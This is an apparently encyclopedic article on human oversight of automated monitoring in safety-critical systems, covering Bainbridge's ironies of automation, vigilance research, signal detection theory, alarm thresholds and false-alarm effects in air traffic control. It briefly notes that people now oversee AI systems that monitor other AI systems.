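# Human oversight of automated monitoring in safety-critical systems and its gradual adoption

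## Automated monitoring and the human who remains responsible

Automated monitoring is the use of a device or program to watch a process and to signal, or act, when it detects a dangerous state. Examples include smoke detectors, cockpit systems that warn pilots of another aircraft on a converging path, equipment that brakes a train after it passes a red signal, and bedside devices that sound an alarm when a patient's heart rhythm changes. In aviation, railways, power plants, hospitals and road transport, such devices now do much of the watching that people once did. A person, the *supervisor*, still oversees most of these monitors and can respond to them, override them or take over from them. The supervisor is usually held responsible when something goes wrong.

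AI developers have recently begun to put people in the same position, overseeing AI systems that read what other AI systems do and flag what looks harmful. People in the older fields have had much longer to learn what the position demands, and psychologists were already uneasy about it in 1951.

### A pressure alarm, from sensor to valve

A chemical plant might have a vessel that normally runs at 8 bar and could burst somewhere above 15. A sensor turns the pressure into an electrical signal, and a controller compares that signal several times a second with a limit that an engineer has set at 10 bar. When the reading crosses the limit, a horn sounds in the control room and a tile lights up on a panel. The operator silences the horn, reads the tile, and checks the neighbouring gauges to work out whether the pressure is really rising or the sensor has failed. The alarm does not lower the pressure,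 so if the rise is real, she opens a vent valve or cuts the feed.

Engineers often analyze such a chain with a scheme from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: gathering information, interpreting it, deciding what to do, and acting. In the example, the sensor gathers the information, the controller does one very simple piece of interpretation, and people do everything after the horn sounds.

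A designer could draw the line elsewhere, and separately at each stage. A gauge with no alarm automates only the gathering. Software that combines pressure with temperature and flow and displays "probable blockage in the outlet" automates much more of the interpretation. If it also recommends opening the vent, it automates part of the deciding. A trip that cuts the feed at 12 bar without anyone's consent automates all four stages for that one emergency. The acting can also be automated first, as when a motor turns a heavy valve at the press of a button but the operator still does the gathering, interpreting and deciding. How much authority a machine should have within a stage is a further, contested choice.

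The scheme describes equipment better than it describes people. In a reply to Kaber's comments, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him that models built on human information processing may fail to capture how operators behave in complex systems. That seems right for the plant, where a good operator may start venting before she has finished her diagnosis, or glance at the gauge because she already suspects the outlet.

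### Three jobs under one name

"Monitoring" can refer to three different tasks. One is watching the process, which means scanning the gauges for trouble whether or not a horn has sounded. Another is answering alarms, which means judging a signal and acting on it. Someone also has to check the monitor itself, to find out whether the sensor is still accurate, whether 10 bar is still the right limit, and whether the horn would sound at all. A person can be excellent at answering alarms and never learn that one of them has failed, because a failed alarm is silent, just as a working one is when the pressure is within its limit.

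*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes a "task layer" from an "oversight layer". Its example is an AI tool that marks possible bleeding in CT scans of the head. The task layer includes the radiologists and emergency clinicians who review the marks and treat the patient, while the oversight layer includes the senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses and the safety officer who tracks whether the tool's performance drifts. Some oversight happens while a patient waits, and some uses results gathered over days or weeks, because a slow decline in accuracy may not show in any one scan.

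In many control rooms, one person sets the goals of a process, monitors it and steps in when necessary, while a computer runs it from moment to moment. Engineers call this arrangement *supervisory control*. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) attributes the change from manual to supervisory control mainly to the arrival of the computer.

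### Keeping score

A human or automated monitor can miss a real danger or raise a false alarm. Suppose the plant logs one reading an hour, or 8,760 a year, and the vessel is in danger during 4 of those hours. The alarm sounds in 3 of the 4, missing one, and also in 20 hours when nothing is wrong.

The 3 detections are *hits*, the undetected danger is a *miss*, and the 20 needless signals are *false alarms*. The *hit rate* is the share of real dangers that the monitor detects, here 3 out of 4, or 75%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that set it off, here 20 out of 8,756, or about 0.23%. The *base rate* is how often the danger occurs among all cases, here 4 out of 8,760, or roughly once in 2,200 hours. The base rate depends on the vessel and how people run it, so a better alarm does not change it.

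These numbers can measure the alarm device alone or the device and its operator together, and the two scores may differ considerably. If the operator mistakes one of the three true alarms for a sensor fault and does nothing, that alarm still counts as a hit for the device but as a miss for the two together.

### Answerable, with or without the means to act

The supervisor provides what is usually called *human oversight*. Gaube and colleagues define it as a deliberate activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system, in which one or more people are expected both to monitor the system and to intervene when their judgement, a set criterion or the law calls for it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, uses a similar definition. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) also distinguishes "meaningful" oversight,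 in which the person's involvement is more than a formality, from "effective" oversight, which tangibly improves outcomes.

Both definitions require that the person be able to do something. In *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025) specify that the overseer needs both enough knowledge to understand what the system is doing and the causal power to change it. A person can be made answerable without having either. For example, an employer can make an operator answerable for the vessel in her job description, then give another department control of the vent valve. Gaube and colleagues warn that such an arrangement creates an illusion of human control.

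Human overseers may lack formal authority. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm. In other cases people have formal authority but hesitate to use it because they fear the system will later turn out to have been right.

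The human may also have too little time to take over. Saghafian and colleagues cite a 2019 review of automated driving which found that people often need about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task before they can take control of the car. At 100 kilometres an hour, the car travels 750 metres in that time, and the driver may be legally in charge throughout without being in control. Saghafian and colleagues see a general pattern in highly automated systems, in which operators become less involved and understand less while their responsibility stays the same. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act nevertheless relies on human overseers for high-risk AI systems, so this gap between responsibility and control also has legal consequences.

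### Why the watching went to machines

The classic statement of how to divide work between people and machines comes from air traffic control. In the report *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951), ten psychologists, including Fitts as editor, planned research for a future American system. It contains eleven short statements, now known as the Fitts list, about what people did better and what the machines of the day did better.

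| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Reacting fast, and applying large forces smoothly |
| Seeing or hearing patterns | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and adapting procedures | Holding information briefly, then clearing it |
| Keeping a great deal in memory for years and recalling what matters | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
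| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Taken literally, the list means giving machines every task they do better. Watching for danger is hard to assign because it falls on both sides. Picking out a faint signal is the first item in the human column, but making the same comparison every second, all night, across hundreds of gauges is routine, simultaneous work that belongs in the machine column. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee behind the report, expected disagreement on this point. He wrote in his foreword that readers might question the view that people are "extremely poor monitors of machines" and that machines should carry the main responsibility for monitoring, and he thought research could settle the question.

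De Winter and Dodou note that by the end of the twentieth century, computers usually collected the data and ran the automatic controls, while operators still diagnosed problems, planned and made decisions. They see the list's great merit as capturing the main regularity of automation, that designers automate a function when a machine does it better than a person. They concede that some of the eleven entries have aged. Computers, for example, had overtaken people at certain kinds of pattern recognition well before 2011.

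In 1962 Fitts himself called the list "trivial and somewhat misleading". Sidney Dekker and David Woods objected in 2002 that people and computers do not have fixed strengths which a designer can simply swap. When a machine takes over a task, the person's remaining work changes, often in ways nobody planned. This objection does not refute the regularity that de Winter and Dodou describe, but it means that comparing separate skills cannot predict how well a person will do the remaining work.

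Fitts and his co-authors had anticipated some of this, in passages that later readers mostly ignored. They urged great caution about assuming that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over after a breakdown. They expected pilots who relied on automatic landing equipment to lose skill at manual landings. They recommended giving human operators active roles, since activity keeps people alert and aware of the situation.

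### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, then at University College London, first made the full argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. By an irony she meant an outcome directly opposite to the one people expected. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, describe an irony more sharply as a solution that makes the problem bigger.

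Her argument starts from a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and wants to remove them. The designer automates everything he can specify and leaves the operator whatever he cannot work out how to automate. Nobody has picked these remaining tasks because people are good at them, and together they may not form a coherent job. Typically, the operator has to check that the automatic system is working and take over when it is not.

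Taking over from automatic controls requires manual skill. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. This skill decays without use, so an expert who has spent years watching the automatic controls may have become a novice without knowing it. Something is probably also wrong with the plant when she takes over, so the job requires more skill than usual from someone whose skill has declined.

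Knowledge deteriorates in a similar way. People retrieve best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a worry that the supervisors of her day, many of them former manual operators, were relying on skills that their successors would never acquire. Operators also need shorter-lived knowledge of what the process is doing now and what it will do next. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before a shift to build up this knowledge, but an operator who has just been called to the panel by an alarm has to act without it.

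Bainbridge thought checking the automatic system was the worse task, although it looks easier. People cannot keep watching a source effectively when almost nothing happens, so the plant needs an automatic alarm, but someone must still notice when the alarm fails. Operators will not closely check a system that has worked acceptably for a long time. Managers sometimes try to force attention by requiring a written log, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

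Bainbridge called monitoring the computer's decisions an impossible task. The plant's owners installed the computer because it makes certain decisions faster than a person, using more variables and more exact criteria. The person monitoring it therefore cannot verify those decisions as the computer makes them, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the owners automated the decisions because human judgement was inadequate, that person's sense of what is acceptable is a poor standard.

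The step is more convincing for some monitors than for others. An operator can check the 10-bar alarm by reading a second gauge and making the comparison herself, but she cannot check software that infers a blockage from forty variables this way. The more a monitor computes beyond what its supervisor could work out in the time available, the harder it is to check, and often the more useful it is.

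Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within seconds, whatever it cost. If nobody could build one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the process should not exist. Where the plant could safely keep running for several minutes, a person might have time to work out what was happening and shut it down. She also concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the largest investment in training, because ordinary work gives the operator so little practice. Organizations tend to resist budgeting for this training.

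Bainbridge's paper is a short argument supported by other people's studies, whose results are mixed. In one, which A. R. Ephrath had presented only as a talk, operators performed worse with computer assistance because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. In another, by Ephrath and L. R. Young, people did better with manual control when they managed a single control loop, but better with an autopilot in a busier cockpit simulator. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, were still using case studies from three fields to find where the ironies persisted. Much of Bainbridge's argument depends on one factual premise, that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a quiet display effectively for more than about half an hour. For that, Bainbridge relied on vigilance research that N. H. Mackworth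 published in 1950.

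## Why people miss rare signals on long watches

The half-hour limit in Bainbridge's argument goes back to a wartime problem with radar. British aircrews hunting German submarines over the Bay of Biscay had to watch their screens for small blips, often throughout a long flight. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but according to National Academies Press' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, they missed more and more blips as the watch went on. In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*).

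### The clock test

Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a six-inch pointer that moved around a blank white face in equal steps, one per second. About every two minutes on average, the pointer skipped a step, jumping twice the usual distance. The watcher's only task was to report these double jumps. Some people watched for two hours without a pause, some for one hour, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

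In Mackworth's two-hour watch, detections fell by about 10 percent after the first half-hour and then declined more gradually until the end. Psychologists call this loss the *vigilance decrement*. It probably begins earlier than Mackworth's half-hour averages suggest. Later reviewers of many such experiments estimated that at least half of the final loss occurs in the first 15 minutes, and Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, complained that averaging over 10 to 30 minutes hides the period when performance changes fastest.

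Shalev concludes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that people cannot maintain performance over long periods, and Bainbridge drew a similar conclusion from Mackworth's work. Mackworth's results support a weaker claim. His watchers' detection rate fell early and did not recover without help, but they kept detecting double jumps throughout the two hours.

A half-hour break restored performance completely. Feedback on how well the watchers were doing also reduced or removed the decrement, and so did a telephone call in the middle of the watch. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, count the call as an interruption and say that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. But by Shalev's account, the caller encouraged the watchers to try harder in a single message after an hour, and detections rose sharply. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the encouragement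 from that of the interruption. Waiting for the call also lowered performance overall.

Another group had a second display showing an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth told them to be on high alert then and to expect more signals. These instructions made no difference, so knowing that a period matters does not seem to be enough to keep people watching well through it.

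### Two ways to miss a signal

A watcher can miss a double jump because it looked like an ordinary one, or because she half saw it and decided not to report it. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from the hit rate alone, but *signal detection theory* lets them do so, at least in principle, by also using the false alarms.

Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain the theory with two overlapping bell curves. Every event gives the watcher some amount of evidence that it is a signal. Harmless events usually give little and real signals usually give more, but both vary, so a harmless event sometimes looks more suspicious than a real signal. The watcher reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds her threshold. Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The threshold, c, is measured from the midpoint between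 them, so that zero is neutral and a positive value means she is reluctant to report. Both follow from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(2%) is about −2.05.

Suppose a radar operator sees 20 real blips and 200 harmless ones in each half-hour. In the first half-hour she reports 17 of the real ones and 4 of the harmless ones, for a hit rate of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. Then d′ = 1.04 + 2.05 = 3.09, and c = −½(1.04 − 2.05) = 0.51. In the last half-hour she reports 14 real blips and 2 harmless ones, or 70% and 1%. Now d′ = 0.52 + 2.33 = 2.85, and c = −½(0.52 − 2.33) = 0.90. The lower d′ means she has become slightly worse at telling real blips from harmless ones, and the higher c means she has become much more reluctant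 to report any blip.

Other explanations would produce the same fall in hits with different numbers of false alarms:

| | Hits (of 20) | False alarms (of 200) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half-hour | 17 | 4 | 3.09 | 0.51 |
| Last half-hour, as observed | 14 | 2 | 2.85 | 0.90 |
| If only her threshold had changed | 14 | about 1 | 3.09 | 1.02 |
| If only her discriminability had changed | 14 | about 12 | 2.07 | 0.51 |
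| If she had looked away for about five minutes | 14 | about 3 | 2.66 | 0.80 |

The last row is a problem because an operator who looks away reports nothing, so she has fewer hits and fewer false alarms. The formulas then give a stricter threshold and lower discriminability, even though neither changed while she was looking.

### The dispute over what declines

Donald Broadbent brought signal detection theory to a vigilance symposium in 1961, where he had to explain it to the audience. Until then, most researchers had paid little attention to false alarms or had subtracted them as guesses. Broadbent suspected that people on watch remain just as able to tell signals from non-signals but become less willing to report a signal. He and Margaret Gregory published supporting experiments in 1963, although Klein and Feltmate point out that correct detections did not fall in that study. In their second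 attempt, in 1965, a light flashed every 3.5 seconds, and the signal was an occasional, slightly brighter flash. After each flash, people said whether it was a signal and whether they were sure. Their ability to tell signals from other flashes again showed no decline.

Jane Mackworth and Taylor reached the opposite conclusion in 1963. They asked people to detect brief pauses in a continuously moving clock hand, and found that discriminability fell over the watch. It fell even in a forced-choice version, where people had to choose between alternatives and their readiness to report could not affect the score, so the decline is hard to explain as a change of threshold.

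Part of the disagreement arose because the studies used different tasks. Jane Mackworth later found that discriminability declined with the sweeping hand but not with the jumping pointer of the original clock test. With flashing lights, it declined only when the flashes came quickly. In the 1970s Raja Parasuraman proposed that discriminability declines only when events come quickly and people can recognise the signal only by comparing it with a remembered standard. He tested this with sounds at 15 or 30 per minute. Some listeners had to notice a tone slightly louder than usual, which required remembering the usual loudness, and others had to notice a tone inside a burst of noise. Hits and false alarms fell in all four combinations of task and rate, but discriminability fell only for the louder tone at the fast rate.

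In 1995 See and colleagues challenged this result by combining 42 studies covering 138 experimental conditions. They found that discriminability declined in most of them, including many slow tasks and tasks that did not rely on memory. They interpreted this as evidence that watchers in a wide range of jobs become worse at telling danger from its absence.

In a third account, also from 1963, Jerison and Pickett emphasised the watcher's decisions about whether to attend to the display at all. A person may look elsewhere, doze, or keep her eyes on the screen while thinking about something else. The last row of the table shows that such lapses can produce the results that supporters of the other two accounts each cited as evidence.

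### Why false alarms are too few to settle it

In the radar example, the choice between the threshold account and the attention account depends on whether the operator gave one false alarm or three. Most real data are harder to interpret, because people on watch often give no false alarms at all. If she gives none in either half-hour, the formula for d′ has no finite answer, since z(0%) is minus infinity, and the researcher has to replace zero with some very small rate. If he uses the same rate both times, the fall in hits from 85% to 70% lowers d′ by about 0.5, even if her sensitivity did not change. Her true false-alarm rate might have dropped from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 6,000, as it would if only her threshold had changed, but 200 harmless blips are far too few to detect such a drop.

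Thomson and colleagues used this floor effect to challenge the evidence that discriminability falls in modern vigilance tasks. In their experiment, people watched a stream of words and responded to names of four-legged animals. For one group, the stream also included occasional lures, which were names of animals without four legs and drew more false alarms. Discriminability seemed to fall when the researchers counted all the responses, but not when they compared only the targets with the lures. The change in threshold remained in that comparison.

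Klein and Feltmate accept the warning but think it is unjustified to rule out a loss of discriminability in every kind of watch, because Thomson and colleagues did not consider much of the older literature. Klein and Feltmate had measured a small loss in their own study using A′, a substitute for d′. Simulations have since shown that A′ falls when people merely become more cautious.

A newer method varies the strength of the signal and plots how often people detect it at each strength. Someone who misses even the strongest signals was probably not paying attention. A loss of discriminability flattens the curve, and a stricter threshold shifts it. McCarley and Yamani found all three changes, but Hemmerich and colleagues report that later studies with the same method confirmed only the stricter threshold and the lapses of attention. Loss of discriminability is therefore currently the least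 secure of the three explanations, at least for the kinds of task in those studies. The forced-choice result with the sweeping clock hand is still a reason not to dismiss it, although a lapse of attention could lower a forced-choice score too.

Skinner and Giesbrecht want to settle the question with a task that produces more false alarms. People watch a series of images, most lasting 800 milliseconds, and respond when one lasts 1,120. They start to miss more of the longer images within about three minutes, so a researcher can reproduce the decline several times in a session. But false alarms are still rare in this task, and Skinner and Giesbrecht knew of no one who had reported using it with instructions or rewards that encourage them. Jerison had earlier objected to encouraging false alarms. He thought their scarcity was a clue to what happens on a watch, and that a researcher who induces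 them may end up studying something else.

Why operators miss signals matters for the design of a watch. A device that checks whether the operator is looking could help with lapses of attention, but it would not help an operator who looks at every blip and has become too reluctant to report one.

### Why watchers change

Signal detection theory can describe people becoming stricter about what they report as a signal, but it doesn't explain why they do. One explanation is that they learn how rare signals are. Experiments usually begin with a short practice session in which signals are much more frequent than in the test. People therefore start the test expecting too many signals, and gradually lower their rate of reporting towards the true rate. Craig found strong support for this in 30 published studies. If he is right, some of the decrement is a sensible adjustment of expectations formed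 during practice.

Other theories concern the effort of watching. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (Rann and Almor, 2025) distinguishes *overload* theories, in which watching gradually exhausts a person's mental resources, from *underload* theories, in which watching is monotonous and alertness falls. The first suggests giving operators less to do, and the second more. A third account, *opportunity cost*, holds that people shift their attention when something else seems more worthwhile than watching.

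Rann and Almor tested these theories on 123 people who responded to targets while doing a tracking task in a driving simulator for about 12 minutes. Performance declined at different times on different measures, and the pattern depended on how fast the targets came. They concluded that each theory explains part of the result. Klein and Feltmate surveyed 75 years of experiments and similarly doubt that any single explanation will cover every watch.

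### Laboratory watches and real ones

Laboratory studies probably exaggerate how much detection declines over a long watch. Teichner compared 37 studies of simple visual signals and found most of them poorly controlled. Participants had little practice, and he suspected from his own sessions as a participant that motivation drops with each repetition. Detection of stationary signals declined only slightly, and nearly all of the decline occurred within about 35 minutes. Moving signals produced larger declines, which he attributed partly to tired eyes, so tasks like Mackworth's clock, which has a moving pointer, may show an especially large decline.

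Real displays are also more complicated. In the 1960s, Adams and his colleagues had people watch between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline in performance. Practice can help too. After Fisk and Schneider trained people over several hundred trials, detection became nearly automatic and performance stayed stable through the watch.

But an operator whose detection rate stays stable may still miss many signals, as Adams's participants did throughout. Part of the laboratory decrement may come from learning that signals are rare. An experienced operator already knows this, so she may begin her shift with the strict threshold that a novice reaches after half an hour. Her detection rate would then hardly decline, because it was low from the start. Real dangers are usually much rarer than a double jump every two minutes, and experiments consistently find that people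 detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer. Laboratory experiments could therefore overstate how much detection declines during a shift and understate the share of signals that operators miss overall.

In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) tested vigilance in a task closer to ordinary work. People sat in a simulated car that drove itself for 40 minutes and watched the road for hazards. As the drive went on, they detected fewer hazards and responded more slowly to those they did detect. They also rated the watching as demanding and stressful, which fits the overload theories better than the idea that drivers miss hazards because they are bored.

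The study cannot establish how large the decline would be on a real journey, because a simulator poses no danger and measuring a decline within 40 minutes requires far more frequent hazards than most roads present. It does show that the decline also occurs in tasks other than watching clock hands and flashing lights. On a real road, complacency could add to it, as drivers check less because the car has always coped before. The decline is also hard to dismiss as a laboratory artefact, since Mackworth built the clock because radar crews were already missing submarines.

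## Detection thresholds, rare events and false alarms

An automated monitor does not tire during a long watch, but an engineer still has to choose the threshold at which it raises an alarm. That choice is hardest when the danger is rare, because even a very accurate monitor will then give mostly false alarms, and the people who answer them have to keep taking each one seriously.

### How many alarms are true

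Suppose one case in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor detects 99% of dangerous cases and gives a false alarm in 1% of harmless ones. In a million cases, it detects 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and gives 9,999 false alarms for the 999,900 harmless ones. So 99 of its 10,098 alarms are correct, or just under 1%.

The share of alarms that are true is the *positive predictive value*, or PPV. If h is the hit rate, f the false-alarm rate and p the base rate, then

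PPV = hp / [hp + f(1 − p)]

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of all cases that produce a true alarm divided by the share that produce any alarm. It is easy to confuse with the hit rate, which is the share of dangers that set off the alarm. In this example, the hit rate is 99%, but only 1% of alarms are true.

The alarm is still informative. Before it sounds, the odds of danger are 1 to 9,999, and afterwards they are about 1 to 101. Silence lowers the odds by the same factor, to about 1 to 990,000, since the monitor misses only one danger in the million cases. The *negative predictive value* (NPV), the share of silent cases that are safe, is almost 100% here.

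A higher hit rate would barely change the PPV. Even if the monitor detected all 100 dangers, only about 1% of its alarms would be true. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the PPV to 9%. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 10,000, which is also the base rate. The plant's pressure alarm had 3 hits and 20 false alarms in a year, so its PPV is 13%, even though it sounds in only 0.23% of harmless hours.

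### Choosing the threshold

An engineer can always reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the monitor then misses more dangers. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this trade-off with breast cancer screening. In its example, a radiologist who acts whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 5% finds 80% of cancers and gives a false alarm to 20% of healthy women. If she lowers the threshold to 2%, she finds 95% of cancers but gives a false alarm to 50% of healthy women.

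The better threshold depends on the base rate and on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If 5% of 10,000 women have cancer, the lower threshold finds 75 more cancers and causes 2,850 more false alarms, or 38 for each extra cancer. It is better only if missing one cancer is worse than 38 false alarms.

The general rule follows from comparing the two possible mistakes. Let q be the probability of danger given the evidence, M the cost of missing a danger and F the cost of a false alarm, each compared with the correct response. Silence costs qM on average, and an alarm costs (1 − q)F. The alarm should therefore sound when qM is larger than (1 − q)F, or

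q > F / (F + M)

If a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, the alarm should sound whenever the probability of danger exceeds about 0.1%.

An engineer who works with a sensor reading needs the same rule in a different form. The *likelihood ratio* of a reading is how many times more often it occurs in dangerous cases than in harmless ones. The alarm should sound when this ratio exceeds

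β = [(1 − p) / p] × (F / M)

An alarm should require stronger evidence when the danger is rarer, and less when a miss would do more harm. If the signals with and without danger follow bell curves of equal width, the best threshold is c = ln(β)/d′, where c is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the curves, β is the likelihood ratio at the threshold, and d′ is the distance between the curves' means. Both c and d′ are measured in standard deviations.

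The monitor with a 99% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate has a d′ of 4.65. The table gives its best results in a million cases, 100 of them dangerous, for different weightings of misses against false alarms.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Dangers detected | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 8 | 88% |
| 100 | 91 | about 460 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 97 | about 2,400 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 99 | about 10,000 | 1% |

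If a miss is as bad as 10,000 false alarms, 99% of this monitor's alarms will be false at its best setting. A ratio of 10,000 to 1 is plausible for an aircraft, because a needless climb uses some fuel and takes a few minutes, while failing to detect a mountain could kill everyone on board.

Parasuraman and Riley argued in 1997 that false alarms commonly lead people to neglect automation, often because nobody considered the base rate when setting the threshold. The problem looks harder in the table, since a designer who considers the base rate carefully may still choose a threshold that produces thousands of false alarms. The weak point in the calculation is F, because giving every false alarm the same small penalty assumes that people will keep responding to the true ones. If false alarms teach an operator to ignore the horn, the operator will miss events that the device detects, and the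 calculated threshold will be too low.

### What false alarms and misses do to people

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes two responses to a warning system. *Compliance* means acting when the alarm sounds, and *reliance* means refraining from precautions while it is silent. A plant operator complies when she opens the vent at the sound of the horn. She relies on the alarm when she does not check the gauges because the horn has not sounded.

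In Meyer's analysis, a rational operator's compliance with alarms should depend only on their positive predictive value (PPV), and her reliance on silence only on its negative predictive value (NPV). False alarms should then make her slower to act on an alarm, and misses should make her check more during silence, but neither error should affect the other response.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this on 32 students, who steered a drifting target with a joystick while watching for failures on a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Some had no alarm, some had a perfect one, and the rest had one that was right in 60% of trials. One group's imperfect alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 harmless trials. Another group's never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. These students knew which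 kind of error to expect.

As predicted, students whose alarm was prone to misses steered worse than those with a perfect alarm, apparently because they kept checking the gauge, but they responded to true alarms just as quickly, in about 0.4 seconds.

False alarms worsened students' responses to both the alarm and its silence. Students with the false-alarm-prone system took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, while students with no alarm took 0.91 seconds to respond to the same failures. The students with the false-alarm-prone system also steered badly while the alarm was silent. They seem to have kept checking the gauge, even though they had no reason to because this alarm never missed a failure.

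False alarms may make people distrust the whole system because they are easier to notice than misses. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, tried to make both errors equally noticeable. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images after seeing a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat", and learned after every image whether they had been right. Changing the accuracy of the green cues did not affect compliance with the red ones. But when a quarter of the red cues were wrong, the students stopped using the green cues too, although 90% of those were correct. Noticeability alone therefore does not explain the effect. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear causing a miss more than causing a false alarm, so they go back to checking for themselves whenever they lose any trust in the system.

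The students would also have scored better by following the cue alone. The cue was fairly accurate, but each student gave too much weight to their own less accurate judgment of the image.

Not every study finds false alarms more harmful than misses. In Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), student pilots complied less with a traffic alert as it became more prone to false alarms, but did better at the flying task they performed alongside it. Wiczorek and colleagues cite an experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which a few misses sharply reduced reliance, whereas compliance fell only after a larger drop in positive predictive value (PPV).

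Real signals were also much more common in these experiments than rare dangers are in practice. Half of the trials in the gauge and digit studies contained one. Even for the false-alarm-prone system in the gauge study, 56% of alarms were real (its PPV), which would be very high for an alarm on a pressure vessel, but its users still heard 32 false alarms in 40 minutes.

### The 70% rule

In 2007 Wickens and Dixon tried to establish how reliable an aid has to be before it helps. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) describes their method. They scored 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one, using only studies in which people could see the raw data and knew that the aid could be wrong. The score was positive if the aid significantly improved performance, negative if it significantly worsened it, and zero otherwise.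 A line fitted to the scores crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%. Below that point, an aid was more likely to harm performance than to improve it.

Rein and colleagues, working for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), repeated the analysis using the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. They dropped several studies that lacked a proper comparison, added three others, and found a crossover at 65%. The interval was much wider, from 39% to 72%. Only two of their twelve studies found that an aid did harm, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Without those two studies, they would have had no crossover to estimate.

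"Reliability" in these analyses means the share of all cases in which the aid is right, so the 70% figure is nearly useless for rare dangers. When one case in 10,000 is dangerous, the monitor with a PPV of 1% is right in 99% of cases, but a broken alarm that never sounds is right in 99.99%.

Rein and colleagues had this difficulty with Conflict Probe, software that predicts up to 20 minutes ahead whether two aircraft will come too close. It passed the 65% test when they counted many harmless aircraft pairs as correct silences, and failed when they counted none. They thought the positive predictive value (PPV) was more meaningful to controllers, but in the published experiments they found no reliable relation between an aid's PPV and how much it helped.

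### Crying wolf in air traffic control

The *cry-wolf effect* occurs when people ignore true alarms, or respond to them late, because they have heard too many false ones. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, looked for it in recordings of real traffic. They examined 495 alerts warning controllers that two aircraft were about to come too close. Overall, 45% were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58%.

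*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), the project's conference paper by Wickens, Rice and colleagues, covers five control centres and reports that aircraft did not lose their required separation more often where false alerts were more common. If false alerts had made controllers inattentive, the centres with more of them should have responded to true alerts less often or more slowly. Those centres did leave more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true, and controllers there responded no more slowly. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

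The most likely reason is that controllers were already watching the traffic. A controller who has seen two aircraft converging and turned one of them can recognise a needless alert at once, without having to trust the system in general. The students with the hard-to-read gauge could not do this. The exception in the traffic data fits this explanation, because controllers complied less with alerts about conflicts that were hard to visualise.

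Wickens and colleagues concluded that the alert software did not need substantial changes. Their evidence supports this for the centres they studied, where roughly half of the alerts were true, but it does not cover centres where almost all alerts are false. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from eleven months in West African airspace and judged 313 of them false.

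Estimates also depend on what counts as a bad alert. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimates that in American centres handling cruising traffic, 62% of aircraft conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude alerts were nuisance alerts. These estimates are based partly on how long alerts lasted and whether and when controllers responded. An alert about a real conflict that the controller has already resolved is a nuisance alarm but not a false one, so the 62% does not necessarily contradict the 45%.

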